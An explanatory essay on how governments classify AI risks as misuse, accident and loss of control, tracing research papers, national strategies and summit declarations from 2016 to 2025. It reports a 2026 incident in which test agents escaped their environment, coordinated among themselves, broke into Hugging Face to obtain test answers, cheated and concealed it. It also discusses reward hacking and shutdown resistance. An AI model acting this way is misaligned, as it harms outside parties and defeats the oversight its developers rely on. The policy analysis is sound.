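# How governments sort AI dangers into misuse, accident and loss of control

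## What the three labels mean and what each asks of a government

Since 2016, governments have described the dangers of artificial intelligence mainly under three labels: misuse, accident and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose using AI. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails or behaves unexpectedly. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Some authors write "malicious use" for misuse and "malfunction" for accident.

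The labels matter because naming a danger usually implies where it comes from, who should be held responsible and what would fix it. Political scientists call this framing. An official who thinks of AI mainly as a tool for criminals will ask who can get hold of it. One who thinks of it as an unreliable product will want inspections, and one who fears that it might stop obeying people will want a reliable way to switch it off.

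### Misuse

The presumed cause of misuse is a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. Its malicious use category includes scams, blackmail and other crime, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

Responsibility falls first on the person who does the harm, so policing is the obvious remedy. But the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or working for a government, so officials look for ways to act earlier. They can press companies to limit access by refusing certain requests, checking who their customers are or keeping a model off the market. They can also ask for dangerous-capability tests, in which specialists try to find out before release how much a model would help someone build a weapon or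 break into a computer network. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Access limits work badly for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

Ordinary security measures also help against misuse. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) describes an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

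### Accident

In an accident, an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. For example, it invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad advice, and someone relies on it. The risk is greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

For accidents, the responsible party is the company that built the system or put it to use. Governments can apply the remedies they use for cars, medicines and aircraft, including technical standards, outside audits, a duty to report failures, and liability, the legal obligation to pay for damage. Liability gives companies a reason to spend money on preventing accidents, provided that victims can win their cases. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company was careless, which is hard when even the developers cannot fully predict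 how a model will behave. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless.

### Loss of control

In loss of control, the presumed cause is the system's own behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for it. The system would need certain abilities, such as deceiving the people who monitor it, recognising when it is being tested and working alone for long periods. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against its makers' intentions, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or permission to run code and move money.

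Researchers use the term misalignment for an AI system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. It can arise without any flaw that an inspector would notice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

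Responsibility for loss of control is harder to assign. The developer made the system, but by definition neither the developer nor anyone else can put things right afterwards. Damages paid after such an event would do little good, so safeguards have to exist beforehand. They include human oversight of what systems do, the legal and technical power to shut them down, limits on what they can reach, and alignment research, which aims to make systems reliably do what people intend. Governments arguably become responsible too, since only they could order a shutdown across a whole industry. Keeping AI out of power grids or banks also means giving up its benefits there, and nobody knows how likely or how near the danger is.

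The usual associations look like this, although real policies mix them:

| Label | Presumed cause | Responsible party | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person who intends harm | The user, then whoever gave the user access | Access limits, policing, dangerous-capability tests |
| Accident | A faulty or badly tested system | The developer or the company that deploys it | Standards, audits, incident reports, liability |
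| Loss of control | A system that acts against its makers' intentions and that people cannot stop | The developer, and governments that failed to prepare | Human oversight, shutdown powers, alignment research |

### One incident under all three labels

Officials could use every row of that table for a single event in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said it had contained the intrusion and gone to the police, but did not know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

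OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could hack. For the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left off the protections used in its public products. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

Chris Painter testified about the incident at a Senate subcommittee hearing in September. He is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and investigated the breach. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, urged policymakers to work from reliable facts about what AI systems have done. According to Liu, he said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The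 agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter described the Hugging Face break-in as "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

Seen as a hacking-capability problem, the breach matters mainly because a model can now do such a thing, and the next person to direct one might be a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Hugging Face's report to the police fitted the misuse label while the attacker was unknown. It fitted less well once the attacker turned out to be a company running a test, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The model's capability was still a reason for government testing, however. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the federal government, with its national laboratories and experts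 in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security, must lead in testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models.

Others saw the same events as a testing failure by a developer that had removed its safeguards, trusted an enclosure that did not hold, and noticed late. OpenAI's July statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026), drawing on a later account by OpenAI, reports that the agents first opened unauthorised channels in May and that the company detected them only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had gone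 public. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" in a letter to the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The proposals that follow resemble transport regulation. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Representative Greg Casar, in The National (2026), called for mandatory independent safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. In Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. They cautiously compared the breach to a plane crash, and pointed out that the only outsiders to examine it had done so with OpenAI's consent.

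The attack on Hugging Face can be classed as AI outside human control because nobody told the agents to carry it out. They coordinated among themselves and concealed what they were doing, and METR found that some recognised their actions as unethical and went ahead anyway. Torreggiani and colleagues conclude that the gap between what people intend and what such systems do has become a question of "public safety rather than product quality", which supports moving the incident out of the accident row. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, warned that companies which automate their own AI research will run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, with people reduced to the role of a board of directors. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu,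 proposes a kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules.

OpenAI did not strictly lose control under the definition, because control was hard but not impossible to regain. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Torreggiani and colleagues cite, treated the break-in as one of the clearest warnings so far that people might lose control of AI. Still, the event weakened the assessment Bengio and colleagues had made in February, that AI systems showed the relevant abilities only in rudimentary form, in particular laboratory settings, and reliably failed at longer tasks. By July, hundreds of agents had worked together for days and broken into a real company.

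The remedies demanded did not always match the label used. The hearing, titled "Rogue AI", was about agents acting beyond human control. Yet Hawley pressed for strict developer liability and Painter for more public disclosure, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), and both remedies belong to the accident label. One likely reason is that liability already exists in law, whereas shutdown powers over AI companies would need a new statute and, in part, technology that does not yet work well. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal statutes are an awkward fit because they traditionally require proof of human intent, and no human intended the break-in. He suggested strict liability where AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

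### Where the borders move

The three labels are conventions, and authors draw them differently. Bengio and colleagues file loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. This makes some sense, because an agent that goes to the wrong place after learning the wrong lesson in training and a far more capable system that resists correction for the same reason both begin with behaviour that nobody wanted. But the governments that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration named issues of control separately from misuse and cybersecurity. GDN Online, reporting on the UN panel's first assessment in July 2026, also listed the risk of losing control apart from the use of AI for misinformation. The panel's main headings were instead seven subject domains, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026).

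A government that treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction can plausibly leave it to the bodies that already set product standards. Treating it as a separate danger makes it easier to argue for a dedicated institute or a shutdown law.

Some dangers fit two labels at once. A person could instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Other harms fit none of the three. Torreggiani and colleagues blame competition for pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. This is close to what researchers call structural risk, which is harm that comes from changed incentives and competition, with no single culprit or faulty system.

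### The two senses of "systemic risk"

Another term, "systemic risk," causes confusion because the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's AI Act use it differently. In the report, systemic risks come from the wide deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. The report discusses two, the effects on jobs and the effects on human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. The Act uses the term for the "risks of large-scale harm" that the most capable general-purpose models pose.

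The two meanings of "systemic risk" can lead to opposite classifications. If ordinary AI tools gradually eliminated a large share of clerical jobs, that would be a systemic risk in the report's sense, but normally not under EU law, because no single powerful model would be the source. If one very capable model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that would be a systemic risk under EU law, but the report would class it as malicious use.

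### Strategies, hearings and declarations

How much a label matters also depends on the kind of document it appears in. A strategy is a government's published plan. It can steer ministries and budgets, but by itself it imposes no duties on private companies, and the next government can drop it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) is the printed record of a hearing on one such strategy, America's AI Action Plan.

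At a hearing, lawmakers question witnesses in public. This produces a record, such as the written testimony available on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page, but nobody has to act on it. A committee can compel a witness to attend with a subpoena, but a witness who is only invited can decline, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did for the September hearing. Reports by lawmakers are not binding either. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, and Congress has done little about it.

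Courts enforce statutes, so the people drafting them have to define exactly what a label covers. A summit declaration is a joint political promise by governments that no court will enforce, but it can still lead to action. The Bletchley Declaration placed no obligation on any AI company, but the governments at that summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

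## How the labels moved from research papers into national strategies, 2016 to 2022

Most of this vocabulary came from a small number of researchers. Dario Amodei was the first author of the 2016 paper that set out the accident label and the last of 26 authors on the 2018 report about misuse. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, worked on the 2018 report and co-wrote a 2019 article that called the two labels too narrow. Officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and London then borrowed the parts that suited them, which included very little about loss of control.

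### Accidents as an engineering problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. Its six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong goal, or may be able to judge good behaviour but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right goal, the system may learn the wrong lesson because its training data were poor or too limited.

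The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated accident risks with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because the quickest route runs through it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. It might experiment with a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

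Such faults are hard to fix. If the robot were penalised according to how much the room differs from its starting state, it would also resist changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but this doesn't help when stopping suddenly would be dangerous, such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

Amodei and colleagues knew of a more alarming scenario, in which a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, pursues a badly chosen goal. They set it aside because they thought it could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The paper briefly mentions, in a passage about side effects, that a system might stop a person from shutting it down. It thus treated loss of control as an extreme kind of accident and gave it no separate name. This probably made the subject easier for working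 engineers to take seriously. It also suited officials, who could cite the paper's example of a cleaning robot without embarrassment.

The scheme traces an accident to a stage in the technical design, so it doesn't easily cover accidents caused by a manager releasing a product too early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real cases to find the parts of each case that the original categories leave out.

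### Misuse as a security problem

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) did for misuse what the earlier paper had done for accidents. It came out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report defined malicious use loosely, as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and considered only technology that existed or could plausibly exist within five years.

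"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) mainly argued that AI would reduce the human work needed for an attack. A criminal who wants to deceive people by email can send one crude message to a million addresses, or spend days researching a single victim and write something convincing. If AI does the research and the writing, the criminal can send convincing messages to many victims. More people can then carry out such attacks, and they can attack more targets. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that people could not carry out without AI, such as directing a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. They thought AI-enabled attacks would be more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

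"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) divided the threats into those to digital, physical and political security. Political threats included propaganda and fake videos, as well as governments using AI to watch and manipulate their own citizens. The report's suggested remedies included assessing the risks of research before publishing it and giving outsiders access to some systems only through a central, licensed service. These suggestions were uncomfortable for a field used to publishing openly, and they anticipated the access limits that officials now associate with misuse.

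Brundage and colleagues also distinguished misuse from accidents. They wrote that AI safety research deals with unintended harm, while their report dealt with harm that somebody intends. They knew this left out some threats that involve no malicious person. Competitors might cut corners on safety in a "race to the bottom", or fast autonomous weapons might cause a conflict to escalate. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but put them outside the scope of the report.

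### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, covered what the misuse report had left out. They wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach". They objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, where someone does something malicious or a system does something unexpected. Policy then concentrates on that person or the system's engineer, although the causes often reach much further back.

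They offered the First World War as an illustration. According to one well-known interpretation, Europe's railways helped bring the war about because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians dispute this account, but the mechanism is easy to apply to AI. If AI made it possible to track submarines and missile launchers that had previously been safe from attack, a state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might strike first in a crisis, even if its intentions were defensive and no AI system took part in the fighting.

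Structure also shapes how people build AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Changing these incentives would have helped more than improving the software.

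Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted shared rules and institutions, and they wanted historians and social scientists to join the computer scientists. Legislatures and courts can change incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no such authority exists between countries, which makes structural risk the hardest kind for a single government to act on.

It is also unclear whether structural risk belongs in the same list as the other two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives, so asking what share of AI risk is "structural" makes little sense. That seems right as analysis, but it is awkward for a ministry, because officials can assign a department and a budget line to a category of risk much more easily than to a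 point of view.

### The quarrel over the word "accident"

Some people worried about superintelligence thought the accident label would help others take their concerns seriously. In about 2017 a contributor to an online forum proposed that they say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk" wherever possible, because "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction. "AI accidents" would put everything on one scale, from a self-driving car crash, through a household robot that cooks the cat because its owner asked for dinner, to a superintelligent system with a disastrous goal. Sceptics could then agree about the lower end of the scale without accepting the upper end.

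The contributor was thinking particularly of government offices, where an official in a strict hierarchy risks ridicule by bringing up human extinction. An agenda item called "AI accidents" already covers very large accidents, and anyone who wanted to exclude them would have to argue for it.

Others on the forum thought the name would be more widely accepted but less clear. Researchers and officials might agree that preventing accidents matters while thinking only of cars. Computer science departments could relabel ordinary work as accident prevention to get the funding, as one commenter said chemists had done when nanotechnology was fashionable. A deeper objection was that "accident" suggests a single departure from normal operation, whereas the longer-term worry is about systems whose normal operation leads to disaster. The proposal's author replied that money was more likely to spill over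 into long-term safety if the two fields shared a name.

Government officials readily adopted the lower end of the scale but seldom adopted the upper end, which fits the critics' fears better than the author's hopes.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger criticized the two labels on other grounds in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably final.) He thought "accident" excuses developers by suggesting that nobody could have seen the harm coming, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain, although hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He expected instead that people who know a technology is dangerous will accept some of the danger in exchange for a large personal benefit, much as they do with climate change. He considered most existential risk from AI structural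 and asked others to stop presenting the two labels as if they covered every case.

Several replies were about how people use these words in ordinary English. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded more forgiving because it implies that no particular company was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but replied that blaming developers leads people to think more careful developers would solve the problem. Steven Byrnes noted that Jimmy Carter appointed a commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that its report assigned plenty of blame.

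Byrnes also defended the distinction. When he told people that an AI system might kill everyone against its makers' wishes, they tended to assume he meant that somebody would use AI to kill everyone, so he needed words to separate the two. Rob Bensinger agreed, and thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor. But Byrnes accepted Krueger's narrower claim that accident and misuse together do not cover all existential risks. If two countries told their AI systems to win a war and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not call that an accident or misuse.

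A comment on Whittlestone's article suggested that a scale lawyers already use would work better than either word. It runs from intent through a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance one should have known about) to pure accident. Most of what Krueger feared falls in the middle. Senator Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face test "reckless", which also falls there. However, the scale applies only to people and companies, and it measures how much they are to blame, not whether anyone can still stop the system.

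### The first national strategies

The White House moved first, in October 2016, when it published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* after five public workshops and 161 written submissions. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Amodei had spoken at the workshop on safety and control, and the council reproduced the whole list of cleaning-robot problems only four months after the paper appeared. It concluded that AI researchers had much to learn from people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges, and recommended that professional societies work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It also recommended that regulators start from existing rules when AI was used in cars or drones.

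The council dealt with misuse mainly under cybersecurity, noting that AI would help both attackers and defenders. It described loss of control quite fully, including the idea that machines might design better machines until people could no longer understand or control them. In the worst version of what the council called a "dystopian vision", humanity dies out. The council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

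It argued that a government should do nearly the same things whether or not the fears are justified, namely deal with current security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked for years on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, was nonetheless pleased. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because a government had acknowledged the discussion and recommended research.

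China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan is mainly an industrial programme, which aims for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China must also ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The measures for doing this mostly fit the accident label. They include legal responsibility for harm, traceability, safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, and tests of AI products. The State Council also wanted heavier penalties for data abuse and privacy violations.

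In Chinese policy, "secure and controllable" technology has often meant technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. The State Council's plan uses the phrase close to its call to occupy the "technological commanding heights", so "controllable" may not refer to human control over AI. The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control when it mentions "robot alienation", which it leaves undefined and lists among the shared problems that countries should study together. It also looks forward to AI that can detect changes in the psychology of groups and so help to maintain "social stability", a use that Brundage and colleagues would soon list as a threat.

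The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) opened by saying that AI "is not science fiction", then turned to digital assistants and self-driving vehicles. The Commission focused on products and the rights of the people they affect. It promised a report on whether the Union's safety and liability rules still worked for AI, which it published in February 2020 with a White Paper, *On Artificial Intelligence – A European approach to excellence and trust*. The safety report, reproduced by EU Monitor, described the Union's existing product rules as "robust and reliable" but under strain from AI and connected devices. A law firm's summary on JD Supra treated the two documents as a guide to how governments might change product law.

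The White Paper mentioned criminal uses of AI, but its proposals concerned "high-risk" applications in fields such as health care and transport. Suppliers would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Oversight meant that a person could check or overrule a particular decision, which is very different from the problem of a system that nobody can stop. The Commission turned these proposals into its draft of the AI Act a year later.

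The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Its members came from technology companies, universities and the defence world. The report concluded that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It focused on misuse, mostly by rival states that would use AI for disinformation, hacking and mass data collection. The report treated accidents as a problem of confidence, because soldiers will not rely on systems that fail unpredictably. It addressed human control in a military context, recommending that the United States affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

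The structural argument would also have fit this document better than any other. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples had already come from the commission's vice-chair, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, who said that the United States would probably hand lethal decisions to machines only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw this as a trap in which competition makes everyone less safe. The commission treated the same competition mainly as a reason to spend more and move faster.

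The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 was the exception. In it, ministers said they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, and "non-aligned" means misaligned. The strategy's next paragraph covered dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. The strategy later paired "bad actors using AI" with "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", which comes close to the distinction between misuse and loss of control.

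The UK strategy backed its sentence on long-term risk with limited commitments. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, and the government would monitor AI progress more closely. The passage included no budget or legal duty for addressing those risks, while the strategy mentioned £250 million for an AI laboratory in the National Health Service.

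Few of these documents use the three labels as headings. The table shows where each government placed the dangers that the labels describe.

| Document | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | Cyberattacks | Main concern | Described, then set aside |
| China, 2017 | Abuse of data, privacy violations | Liability, product safety, testing | "Robot alienation", undefined |
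| European Commission, 2018 | Minor | Safety and liability of products | Not a theme |
| European Commission, 2020 | Minor | Main concern, with fundamental rights | Human oversight of particular decisions |
| US security commission, 2021 | Main concern, chiefly rival states | Reliability of military systems | Human decision on nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Deepfakes, misinformation, attacks | Bias, safety standards | Named as a long-term risk |

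### Why loss of control stayed at the edge

The simplest reason national strategies gave little attention to loss of control is that officials thought it was far off. The White House council wrote that general AI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years. The council said private-sector experts agreed, although a footnote gave a range from 2030 to centuries. Strategies cover roughly a decade, so officials had little reason to include a danger they expected later than that.

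Ridicule probably played some part. In an interview quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), President Barack Obama said, "Most people aren't spending a lot of time right now worrying about singularity", the supposed moment when machines rapidly surpass human intelligence. He added that people were worried about their jobs. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) suspected that officials in the White House science office were knowingly understating AI's impact to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence, and the council did publish the extinction scenario, so sincere doubt about the timing explains its position at least as well.

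The research papers also played a part, because they gave officials detailed lists of accident and misuse problems but only a few asides on loss of control. Amodei and colleagues had deliberately described safety without superintelligence, and Brundage and colleagues had looked only five years ahead. The two lists matched offices that already existed. Transport regulators could deal with self-driving cars and security agencies could deal with hackers, but no ministry had the job of preparing for an AI system that would not stop.

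The White House's argument that the right policies were the same either way seems to have received too little scrutiny. It holds for research money and better engineering, which would be useful in any case. The council also wanted agencies to track milestones in AI and companies to report when they expected to reach them, a sensible precaution in case the forecast was wrong. But some safeguards, such as a legal power to shut down systems across an industry or limits on what AI agents may do unsupervised, make sense only if loss of control is a real possibility. Governments need years to draft such laws and build the expertise to apply them. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in 2026, ten years before the end of the council's 20-year forecast.

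## Summit declarations: how shared wording was negotiated, 2023 to 2026

Most national strategies before 2022 left out loss of control or set it aside. In November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, 28 countries and the European Union included a version of it alongside misuse in a joint text. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and by the New Delhi summit governments had dropped both the "misuse" and "loss of control" labels.

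The host has the most influence over a summit declaration, because it chooses the subject, draws up the guest list and writes the first draft. Officials from the other countries then propose changes, and a government that dislikes the result can decline to sign. Hosts want as many signatories as possible, especially the large powers, so the easiest way to resolve an objection is often to cut the disputed sentence.

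A declaration's wording can be nearly settled before the summit, as New Delhi's was. On 10 February 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, sent national officials a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. Three days later it circulated the text that the European Commission would endorse for the Union, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The version that governments published after the summit differs from the 10 February draft only in small corrections and the list of names.

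### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's short guidance paper *AI Safety Summit* (2023) set the scope of the first summit, which would concentrate on two dangers from frontier models. The first was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI for a biological attack, a cyberattack or interference with critical systems. The second was loss of control, which the paper described only briefly, as a risk from advanced systems that people would want to be aligned with their values and intentions.

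The officials defined AI safety as preventing harm whether "deliberate or accidental", but ordinary accidents had no heading of their own. The officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and to bodies already working on them, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Critics said this choice neglected people whom AI was already harming. Officials also wanted a small meeting of about 100 participants, which was easier to arrange with a narrow agenda.

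The declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023) kept the host's two dangers, misuse and loss of control, but softened the second. It referred to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

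The other governments also restored much of what the British had left out. An early paragraph calls human rights, fairness, transparency, bias and privacy, among other subjects, "critically important". Later passages cover disinformation and help for developing countries. Governments could classify risks according to their "national circumstances", so no signatory had to adopt the British categories at home.

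The phrase "loss of control" remained in the UK government's summary as chair, which needed nobody else's agreement. The government reported there that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

China endorsed the declaration, as did the United States, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Agreement between Washington and Beijing was the summit's main diplomatic success, and the vague phrase about control probably made it easier. Chinese officials had already used the word "controllable" in the 2017 plan without relying on any theory that AI could escape human control.

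The signatories promised to identify shared risks, build scientific evidence and meet again in 2024. They said developers of powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

### Seoul, May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit (2024), held six months after Bletchley, produced the most exact wording of the series. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign the ministers' statement, which added Mexico and New Zealand as new signatories.

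The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described two kinds of severe risk in terms that a testing laboratory could use. The first is that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model might be able, or inclined, to evade human oversight, for example by bypassing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

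The ministers' wording on systems escaping supervision is much closer to the usual meaning of loss of control than Bletchley's "issues of control". They wrote of a model's "capability or propensity", which allowed that a system might be able to escape supervision but never try. They also used the word "misalignment" alongside misuse. Their account of misuse covered terrorists and criminals but not governments, and it did not list cyberattacks among the severe risks, although the Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity.

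The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the closest any of the four texts came to setting a deadline for governments.

In a separate agreement, sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They agreed to assess their models' risks at every stage, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also agreed to assign staff and resources to the work and to be open with outsiders about it, according to the text in *New voluntary commitments*.

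Each company would set its own thresholds, judge whether it had crossed them, and face no penalty for breaking its commitments. Still, the commitments seem to have led to more change than the declarations did. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents explaining how they would manage risks as their models improved, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of these practices into law.

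### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit (2025), with India as co-chair, and the focus changed. Governments promised to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, and make the technology environmentally sustainable. They announced a platform for "public interest" AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. The International AI Safety Report classes effects on work as a systemic risk, so the Paris text did deal with one kind of danger, but governments proposed only to study it.

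The 2025 Paris summit statement included one short paragraph on safety. In it, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only danger they named in that paragraph was to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, human oversight of advanced systems or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by the time of the Paris summit.

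Officials had considered stronger wording. An early draft described in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) committed governments to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the companies' promises. Hersey also reports that officials dropped the work of the international network of AI safety institutes from the text. In another article, Hersey (2025) describes how coverage of human rights, job protection and the environment also shrank between drafts.

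The change from monitoring to noting probably came before 30 January, the date of a draft printed in Transformer's *Leaked*. That draft already contains the weaker sentence and is almost identical to the final text. Transformer published it with experts' criticism in the week before the summit. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". The organisers did not restore the safety language. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

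China signed, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not.

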